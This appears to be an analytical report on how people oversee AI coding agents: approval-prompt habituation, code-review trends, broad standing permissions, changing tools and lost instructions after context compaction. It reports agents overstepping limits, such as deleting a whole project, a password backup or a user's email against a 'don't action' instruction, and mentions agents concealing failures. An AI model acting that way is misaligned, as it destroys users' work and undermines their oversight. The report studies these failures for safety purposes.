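Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the 97% can't establish it, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose again that one in every 2,000 proposed actions is harmful. Someone who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.95% of prompts. Real users refuse 3%, sixty times as many as this reviewer would.

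Most of those refusals probably have little to do with danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A safe plan can still solve the wrong problem, so people have many more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a request to run the tests. The 39% shows that people will refuse when they have a reason, but not how many of the commands they approved should have been refused.

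In an earlier post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%. A rise from 93% to 97% would mean that the refusal rate had more than halved, but Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way. Even if it did, the rate may have risen because users grew careless or because the agent made more sensible requests. Many users have also set rules that automatically approve whole classes of command, so the rate covers only the requests that still produce a prompt.

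### One dangerous command per tester

To test whether people approve commands they should refuse, researchers need commands already known to be dangerous. Anthropic recruited the 1,053 testers in its experiment through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not cause anything dangerous to run.

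The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

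Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. A human check would be more useful if people noticed the dangers that the automated reviewer missed, but these testers seem to have missed the same ones. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the danger in the allowed commands was harder for anyone to see.

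### Did the testers become less careful?

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

This looks like habituation, which would fit the experiments on security warnings, but it could also reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random who would see the command early and who would see it late. If it didn't, people who approve everything unread may be overrepresented among those who reached their fiftieth prompt, because they get through prompts quickly.

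Suppose half the testers read carefully and stop 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half barely look and stop 4%. If everyone saw the command early, the catch rate would be 17%. For it to fall to 5% without anyone becoming less careful, careful readers would have to make up only about 4% of the people who reached 50 prompts. In this invented example, differences in who reached 50 prompts could easily explain part of the drop, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. An experimenter could remove this doubt by randomly choosing, before each session, which prompt to swap.

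The decline also happened within one session. A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts might start again the next morning, just as people's attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens to someone who uses an agent every day for a year.

### How much does the artificial setting matter?

The testers had little reason to protect the code they were working on. If they assumed the study environment held nothing valuable, approving a destructive command was fairly reasonable, and 13.6% would be lower than the rate at which developers stop such commands on their own machines. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiment can't show which is larger.

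Giving each tester a single dangerous command resembles real use, where harmful requests are also rare, and no tester had seen an earlier one that would put them on guard. But one answer is almost no evidence of how an individual tester usually responds, since someone who approved the command might have stopped nine others like it.

People do much better in some other tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background approved or refused every action an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people blocked 59.6% of these. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

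One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 people approved it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. The catch rate was 68% for the other six actions, which included reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

These participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an unwanted action. Any of these differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Still, the results suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

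The comparison with the automated reviewer has its own weaknesses. In the experiment, Anthropic gave it only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The reviewer was not doing that, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in a separate test. But the swapped-in commands had no connection with what the user had asked for, which probably made them easier to catch for a program that compares actions with the user's instructions. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, it missed 17%, compared with 11% in the experiment, although 52 cases are too few to make much of the difference.

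Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer, would become the default for most subscribers, and it promoted the mode there as a way to let the agent work longer and finish more. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, but the announcement doesn't include the number of testers behind the 17% and the 5%, or how often testers refused harmless commands.

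The programmer Simon Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, wrote the next day that he "absolutely" accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. He also noted that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks on agents. Anthropic had earlier said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

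Flaws of this kind could change the 13.6% substantially, but they would be unlikely to reverse a result of 800 to 6. The decline within sessions is much less certain because it depends on comparing groups that may have differed.

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in actual use, where people had real projects at stake. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

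### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often while it was working, which suggests that growing neglect doesn't fully explain the change in approvals. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

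Anthropic reads this as a change in oversight strategy. A new user approves each action before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view she is still supervising, and may be doing it better because she has learned when the agent needs help.

This is plausible and would be a sensible use of her attention. But auto-approval would increase interruptions somewhat even if she were no more watchful. A person who approves each action can stop the agent by answering no. Once she has switched the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting, so her earlier refusals may now appear as interruptions.

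People also seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Another 7% came from people who already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common categories was about stopping a dangerous action. A user who closely follows whether the agent is fixing a bug may still pay little attention to which files it deletes.

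*SWE-chat (2026)*, a study of real coding sessions, also describes users who stay involved. It sorted sessions by user behavior, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. This suggests that people don't stop paying attention altogether, but correcting the agent's output is different from checking what it asks permission to do.

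The survey by Wu and colleagues bears more directly on permissions. It found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it by checking the remaining requests more closely or by adding safeguards. The survey compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy went with less review in 48 of the 77 combinations, and it did not go with the use of any safeguard in any of 110 comparisons. The correlations were weak to moderate and the data were self-reported, but they are still evidence against the more comforting version of Anthropic's account, in which developers change their oversight strategy as they give agents more freedom.

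The new and experienced users in Anthropic's figures may also be different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning, while people who disliked working that way may have left before reaching 750. Manual approval was also the default, and Anthropic suggests that some new users may take a while to change the setting. It also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

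Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people stepping in less because the agent needed less help. But without a record of the times when someone should have stepped in and didn't, a fall in interventions is as hard to interpret as a rise.

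### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Code review offers a longer record of individual people's decisions. When an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a software project, a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

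Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Both figures are low partly because many reviews are only comments. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. The rise was larger between the first tenth of people's reviews, when they approved 27.9%, and the last tenth, when they approved 42.4%.

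Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are remarks attached to particular lines of code. The average fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than earned trust, because a reviewer who merely trusted the agent more would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

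That inference is shaky, because the number of comments depends on the faults in the code as well as the reviewer's effort. If the code improves, an equally careful reviewer will find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more often, which would produce the same correlation between approvals and comments. A reviewer who trusts the agent for good reason might also inspect less, consistent with the earlier argument about sensible checking.

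Yu and colleagues could measure only the delay between the opening of a pull request and its review, not the time people spent on each review, which might have settled the matter. The median delay rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Nobody spends 13 hours reading a typical pull request, so most of the delay must be waiting. The reviewers may have had a growing backlog, or may have given the agents' work low priority.

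### Could the code have got better?

Suppose that 30 of every 100 pull requests deserved approval at first, that reviewers approved exactly those, and that they later approved 37 of every 100. If 37 deserved approval by then, the reviewers could be just as accurate as before. If only 30 did, at least 7 of the 37 approvals were mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the period.

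The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects to check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' had risen to about 10 percentage points above that.

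This is good evidence that reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. It can't show whether they got used to agents or the agents improved, since either would raise approval only for the agents' code. The fall in approval for human code is also odd, but perhaps developers had begun giving their simpler changes to agents, so the changes they still wrote themselves were harder to get right.

Another test suggests that better code isn't the whole explanation. If new versions of the agents were responsible, approval should depend on the date of a review. Yu and colleagues ran a separate statistical analysis for each of 343 reviewers and found that the number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval, while the date added little to the prediction. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and some of these analyses used as few as 10 reviews, which is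 little data for separating the two effects.

Experience could also improve the code that a reviewer sees. Developers sometimes review work that they assigned to an agent themselves, and over time they may learn which tasks the agent can handle and how to describe them. Their later approvals would then be easier to justify even if the agent had not changed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* suggests such mutual adaptation as a reason projects accepted more pull requests from Claude, Copilot and Devin in the fourth quarter of the period it studied than in the first. Two other agents, Codex and Cursor, had their lowest acceptance rates in the fourth quarter, so adaptation is not automatic.

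In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) used part of the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues. They found that the acceptance rate for Devin's pull requests rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though Devin was taking on more new features, which projects accept less often than documentation. Better code could explain the rise, but so could more lenient reviewers, since acceptance depends on their judgment.

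The mix of agents changed as well. Copilot and Codex entered the collection only in May 2025, and projects accepted Codex's work more often than Devin's. Someone who reviewed Devin in the spring and Codex in the summer could approve more often without changing her standards. The changing mix can't fully explain the increase, because approval rose by 9.1 percentage points among people reviewing Copilot alone. Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and changed little for Codex and Cursor, but none of these three changes was clearly different from zero.

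Copilot's record is the hardest to explain by better code. Pinna and colleagues found that its overall acceptance rate was roughly flat during the same weeks. If its code had improved markedly, acceptance should have risen for everyone, not just for repeat reviewers. But Copilot also moved towards new features, so a flat rate could hide some improvement. Better code and better instructions probably explain part of the rise that Yu and colleagues found, and reduced scrutiny may well explain some of the rest, but nobody can tell from approvals and comments how much each contributed.

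### What practitioners say about themselves

Logs record what people clicked but not why, so the interviews and survey that Salerno and colleagues published in October 2026 are useful here. They recruited their 18 interviewees, half of whom worked in Sweden, mainly through their own professional networks. They based the survey on the interviews and distributed it through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 115 practitioners who took part in the survey, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

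About a third of the 107 respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Salerno and colleagues think the true number who had become less careful is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the change, and people often had more than one. Two interviewees watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, which sounds like earned trust, and 31.8% of survey respondents reported the same. Another clicked through repeated prompts without really looking at them, which sounds more like habituation. Three paid less attention when the agent was working in a controlled environment, where a mistake could do little harm. One said they had three hours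 to deliver a piece of work and decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

A deadline can make someone less careful even if they know the code needs checking and their opinion of the agent hasn't changed. This effect is distinct from trust and habituation, and the person can become careful again as soon as the deadline passes. Not everyone became less careful, and one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

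In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, becoming less careful about routine prompts could be a sensible use of attention. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its dangerous command was also unexpected, and 86% of testers approved it. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, but people can't give a risky request extra attention unless they first notice that it is risky.

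Awareness of the dangers does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues still found a gap after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about an incident presumably doesn't make people careless, but developers who follow news about agents may also be more enthusiastic about them or more honest about their own habits.

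Neither survey followed anyone over time. Practitioners who say they used to be more careful are comparing their present habits with their memory of past ones, and someone who gradually stopped noticing prompts may not remember when it happened. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, who may have had unusually strong views about permissions. The third who said they had become less careful show that many practitioners recognise the change in themselves, but not how large it is or how often it leads to a mistake.

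### Telling earned trust from inattention

The distinction matters to the companies that build agents as well as to the people who supervise them. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this training can reinforce poor oversight. An agent trained on careless approvals would learn to treat anything people failed to notice as something they wanted.

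A rising approval rate could reflect either trust or inattention, and so could a falling number of comments or a rising number of interruptions. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure something that would differ depending on which one is the cause.

| Measurement | If the trust is earned | If attention has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for seriously harmful actions as people gain experience | Stays about the same | Falls |
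| Time spent on routine and risky requests | Falls mainly for routine ones | Falls for both |
| Checking after the agent becomes less reliable | Increases once people see the mistakes | Hardly changes |

The catch rate is the most important measure because it accounts for how many harmful actions there were to catch. Researchers should calculate it separately for serious harm, since a sensible supervisor may let small mistakes through to save time. Anthropic's experiment measured a catch rate only once per person, in a single session. To apply the same measure to code review, researchers would need to know which pull requests were faulty, including those that reviewers approved. They could look for later bug fixes and reverted changes, or ask independent experts to judge a sample of pull requests without knowing which ones the original reviewers had approved.

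Reading time is easier to record, and it is useful when compared across one person's own approvals. A developer who used to spend ten seconds on every request and now spends one second on test runs and ten on deletions has learned which requests need careful reading. If she now spends one second on both, she has either decided that deletions are as safe as tests or stopped distinguishing between them.

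An agent update is a good time to take the third measurement. A new version may be better at most tasks and worse at a few, so a developer's experience with the old one is only partly relevant. If she trusts the agent because of its record, she should check more closely when that record starts to get worse. If she approves requests out of habit, she may continue at the same speed and is less likely to notice the decline.

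## How does permission given once come to cover later actions?

A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so it could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had wanted to allow one clean-up, but the setting allowed every deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of damaged, lost or leaked files, including this case. Even if someone thinks carefully before giving permission, it can end up covering actions they never considered. The permission may have been too broad from the start, the tool or the task may change, or the agent may lose a condition attached to it. Someone may also treat a record of past approvals as a statement of what the person wants.

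### Rules that allow more than they seem to

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let any command that matches a pattern run without a prompt. The rule `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that starts with `python`. A programmer might add it so that the agent can run her scripts. But the same rule lets the agent run any new Python program it writes, including one that deletes files, sends data to another computer or starts other software. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, wouldn't help much, because Python can delete files without it.

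Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had a rule for Python, Node or a similar program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. If those percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had allowed almost anything. If they refer only to people with rules, about half had. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

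These figures don't show how many people misunderstood what they had allowed. Someone working on a disposable machine may have good reason to allow everything. Most programmers surely know what Python can do, though they may not think about it when dismissing a prompt.

According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code ignores very broad permission rules in auto mode, because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer, but restores them when the user leaves auto mode. If a programmer has a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking her, that rule therefore takes effect again when she switches back to manual mode to supervise the agent more closely.

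A broad permission can also start with a narrow question. In one example from the study of file damage, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex's prompt shows a dense line of shell code and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because `sed -i` edits files in place, choosing that answer for a one-word change could allow later edits to quite different files.

The researchers found that the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative, usually because they showed a command but not its effect on files. Some reports involved both. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

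People are much more likely to report damage than an uneventful session, so the reports can't show how often standing permissions lead to damage. Problems with the user's review also contributed to fewer reports than the other two sources of trouble the researchers identified, which were mistakes by the language model (168 reports) and weaknesses in the software that runs the model's commands (218).

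### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which a supplier publishes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Once the user approves a tool, the agent can call it, but the supplier may change the tool in a later release.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a user who had restricted the commands with one shell in mind could no longer be sure what those restrictions allowed.

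Ameur and colleagues examined eight programs that connect agents to such tools or scan the tools for risks. They found no evidence that any of the programs asks for new approval when a tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs, though they could not tell for two of them. VS Code, a widely used code editor, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

They then compared successive releases of 39 public tool packages and found 580 cases where a tool's inputs had changed but old requests still worked. In 412 of these, the change widened the inputs. In at least 76, it added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. A few packages accounted for most of these changes, so the study is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

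A user who insisted on approving every change would have faced 2,004 new approvals across these releases, many for changes as harmless as a reworded description. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a change to a tool's published inputs might give the agent more power, which would have reduced the number to 645. Under this rule, a supplier could still change what a tool did without the user being asked, as long as the tool's inputs stayed the same.

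A cautious user can't look these changes up in the protocol's public registry either, because it keeps no versions of the tools' definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of published tool servers. The 39 packages also gained 907 new tools. A client that requests approval for each tool would request it for these too, but someone who approves a whole package in advance also approves any tools added later.

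### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to tidy a messy folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some passwords for a live system. Claude Code had permission to delete files in that folder, and it deleted all five.

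Qu and colleagues ran 500 such scenarios on four agent products with approval prompts switched off. On one matched set of tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement and left everything else the same, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. They had designed every scenario to tempt the agent to do too much, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

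The rate of overstepping also depended on the agent product using the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. A user who has learned how much freedom a model can handle in one product should therefore be wary of giving it the same permissions in another.

Automated reviewers have trouble with unstated limits too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in three widely used coding agents and found that they approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. But for 132 of the 143 actions, nothing in the user's request or the tools' output explicitly ruled the action out, so it is debatable whether all of these approvals were mistakes.

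When the researchers added the missing rules, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, compared with between 67% and 92% before. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 further runs with explicit rules, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. These results are encouraging, but writing such rules is hard for users, who would have to think of the limits before they know what the agent might try.

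### When the agent loses the condition

Users often attach a condition to a permission, such as "ask me first". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills this window, most agent products have a model summarise the conversation and then continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out the condition, the agent keeps acting on the permission without it.

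In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that a personal AI agent had begun deleting her email without her approval. She had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

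AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue herself. She was not certain it was complete. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't by itself explain why the agent carried on after she had sent it several messages telling it to stop.

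The incident prompted a controlled test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

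The message to continue might have caused some of these deletions even without compaction. But the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it, which suggests that losing the instruction contributed. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already turned "suggest what to delete" into "delete".

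Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that was far from the strongest available in 2026. In their wider tests, they inserted instructions into long conversations, many of them stitched together from unrelated ones, and the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where the first summary after an instruction kept 81% of the 269 requirements that users had stated.

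The summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of limits on what the agent should leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the limits. It can also rediscover much of what it is building by looking at the files, whereas a stated limit may exist only in the conversation.

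Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each new summary draws on the last one. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, the agents began with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, so better models may reduce the problem.

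The study of file damage gives some idea of what this looks like outside the laboratory. In 28 of its 290 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session.

An automated reviewer may miss the agent's mistake because it can lose the user's condition at the same time as the agent. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions that go against a limit the user has stated, such as "don't push". But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them. If users need a guarantee, Anthropic advises them to write a deny rule, which is stored in the settings and applies in every mode.

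As a result, permissions tend to last longer than the conditions on them. The programmer's "don't ask again" will still apply next month, but if she types "check with me before you delete anything", that instruction may be lost the same day. Wang and colleagues had some success using a separate program to pick out the user's conditions and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. A product could also list the current conditions for the user, so that she would notice if one was missing.

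### Treating past approvals as preferences

Some researchers want agents to learn from users' earlier answers and ask fewer questions. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback, then uses them to decide when a coding agent should ask for more input. Another system uses the context and people's earlier decisions to predict their choices about sharing data.

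A system that predicts whether users will approve an action can be accurate and still be wrong about consent, because a click reflects what a user wants only if she is paying attention. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, so a program that always predicted "yes" would almost always be right about what they would click. It would even have been right about the programmer who approved the deletion of her colleagues' branches.

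Mitchell and colleagues argue that training an agent on careless approvals could make the problem worse without anyone intending it. Developers judge agents partly by how often users disapprove, and a tired user may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour whatever made the plan easy to approve, such as a confident summary or a simplified account of the risks. Users then find the agent's plans even harder to question, and their approvals become even less informative.

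Their evidence for this loop is indirect. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and a study of real conversations with Claude in which users favourably rated exchanges that had left them with a less accurate view of reality. They also cite work showing that agents sometimes conceal their failures. These findings make it plausible that approval can be a poor sign of good oversight. But none of them shows an agent becoming easier to approve because its developer trained it on careless permission clicks, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential".

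The strength of the effect would depend on how much developers rely on such clicks. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI systems, which would weaken this loop, although an AI judge trained on human ratings might share their faults. A direct test would train one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of people's sessions and another on approvals from the end, then check whether people miss more harmful requests from the second. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that, before training on approvals, developers audit them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the agent.

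### Asking once or asking each time

Medical researchers have argued for years about how much a single consent should cover. A biobank stores blood samples and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet, so it cannot tell donors exactly what they are agreeing to. UK Biobank, for example, recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them for broad consent, which means agreeing to health-related research in general. With dynamic consent, donors instead use a website or app to follow how researchers use their samples, choose which kinds of study to join and change their minds later.

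Supporters of broad consent argue that donors can make a meaningful decision about an institution and its safeguards without knowing the details of future studies. Asking donors about each study would be slow and could bias the results, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, also worried that dynamic consent would give donors a job that belongs to ethics committees and might lead them to expect personal medical benefits from taking part.

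The main argument for dynamic consent is that people cannot give informed consent to a study that nobody has described to them. A donor who was happy to help cancer research in 2008 might object to a company using her genetic data in 2026. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye and colleagues, 2015) proposed an online system through which donors could receive information and change their choices over time. Such a system need not ask donors about every study, because they can choose to give broad consent instead.

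Dynamic consent has a practical weakness when donors stop replying. A biobank that treats their silence as refusal gradually loses its samples, while one that treats it as agreement is assuming consent again.

A standing permission for an AI agent resembles broad consent, but it usually lacks the ethics committee that makes broad consent defensible. An automated reviewer or an employer's policy on what agents may do can fill part of that role. An approval prompt for every command is more like dynamic consent, but a donor might receive a few requests a year, while a programmer can receive hundreds a day and soon stop reading them. The comparison supports broad permission for routine actions, provided that someone other than the agent checks how that permission is used. It also supports asking again before the agent takes a different kind of action.

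### Taking permission back

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires consent for a specific purpose, but one of its recitals allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research, because scientists often can't name every purpose in advance. The regulation sets no general expiry date for consent, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, states in its guidance that consent ceases to be valid if the use of the data changes considerably. Under that principle, a tool whose scope widened considerably would need new approval.

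Article 7 gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time, and organisations must tell them so before they agree. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the organisation must stop any use that depended on the consent. It must also delete the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it, unless deletion would seriously impair scientific research. Many research projects rely on a legal basis other than consent, so this right doesn't apply to them, although a study's own rules may still let participants leave.

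These rules cover personal data, so they do not govern whether an agent may delete a programmer's branches. They are still a useful standard for agent permissions, and current products don't meet it very well. The programmer can create a standing permission with one keypress, but to withdraw it she has to remember that it exists and find it in her settings. Withdrawal also has to take effect before the damage is done, since it won't bring back deleted files. Yue tried to stop her agent by messaging it from her phone, and when that didn't work, she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

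## Can a check at the start of each session renew consent?

A programmer who chose "don't ask again" in June may have forgotten it by October, even if her agent still uses the permission every day. A check at the start of each session would show her the permission again and let it lapse unless she renewed it.

The start of a session is a good time to ask because she isn't yet absorbed in a bug and can consider the whole job instead of a single command. She can also refuse without throwing away any work, since the agent hasn't done any yet. People do refuse at this stage. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of practitioners said they already set limits before the agent begins.

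A check at the start of a session avoids interrupting the user's work, but she may still answer without thinking, because she opened the agent to get something done and the check delays her. Hospital staff gave the same reason for dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. Cookie banners also tend to appear on arrival, before visitors are absorbed in anything, and few people read them.

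### What people can decide in advance

A person who consents at the start of a session can't agree to an action that nobody has thought of yet. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no one can list everything an agent might do, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Seeing an agent's plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone whose agent did something different from what they thought they had approved.

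She can still consent to a class of actions, such as editing any file in one folder. But it is hard to get people to commit themselves, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found. Before a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

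These participants blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% among people who set no rules and decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Before the day began, all participants gave their views on example actions, and some were stricter then than they were later. On 56 occasions, the agent requested an unwanted action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and the participant's rule was "ask". Participants approved 24 of these requests. A "never" rule would have held them to their earlier answer, but in this study such rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

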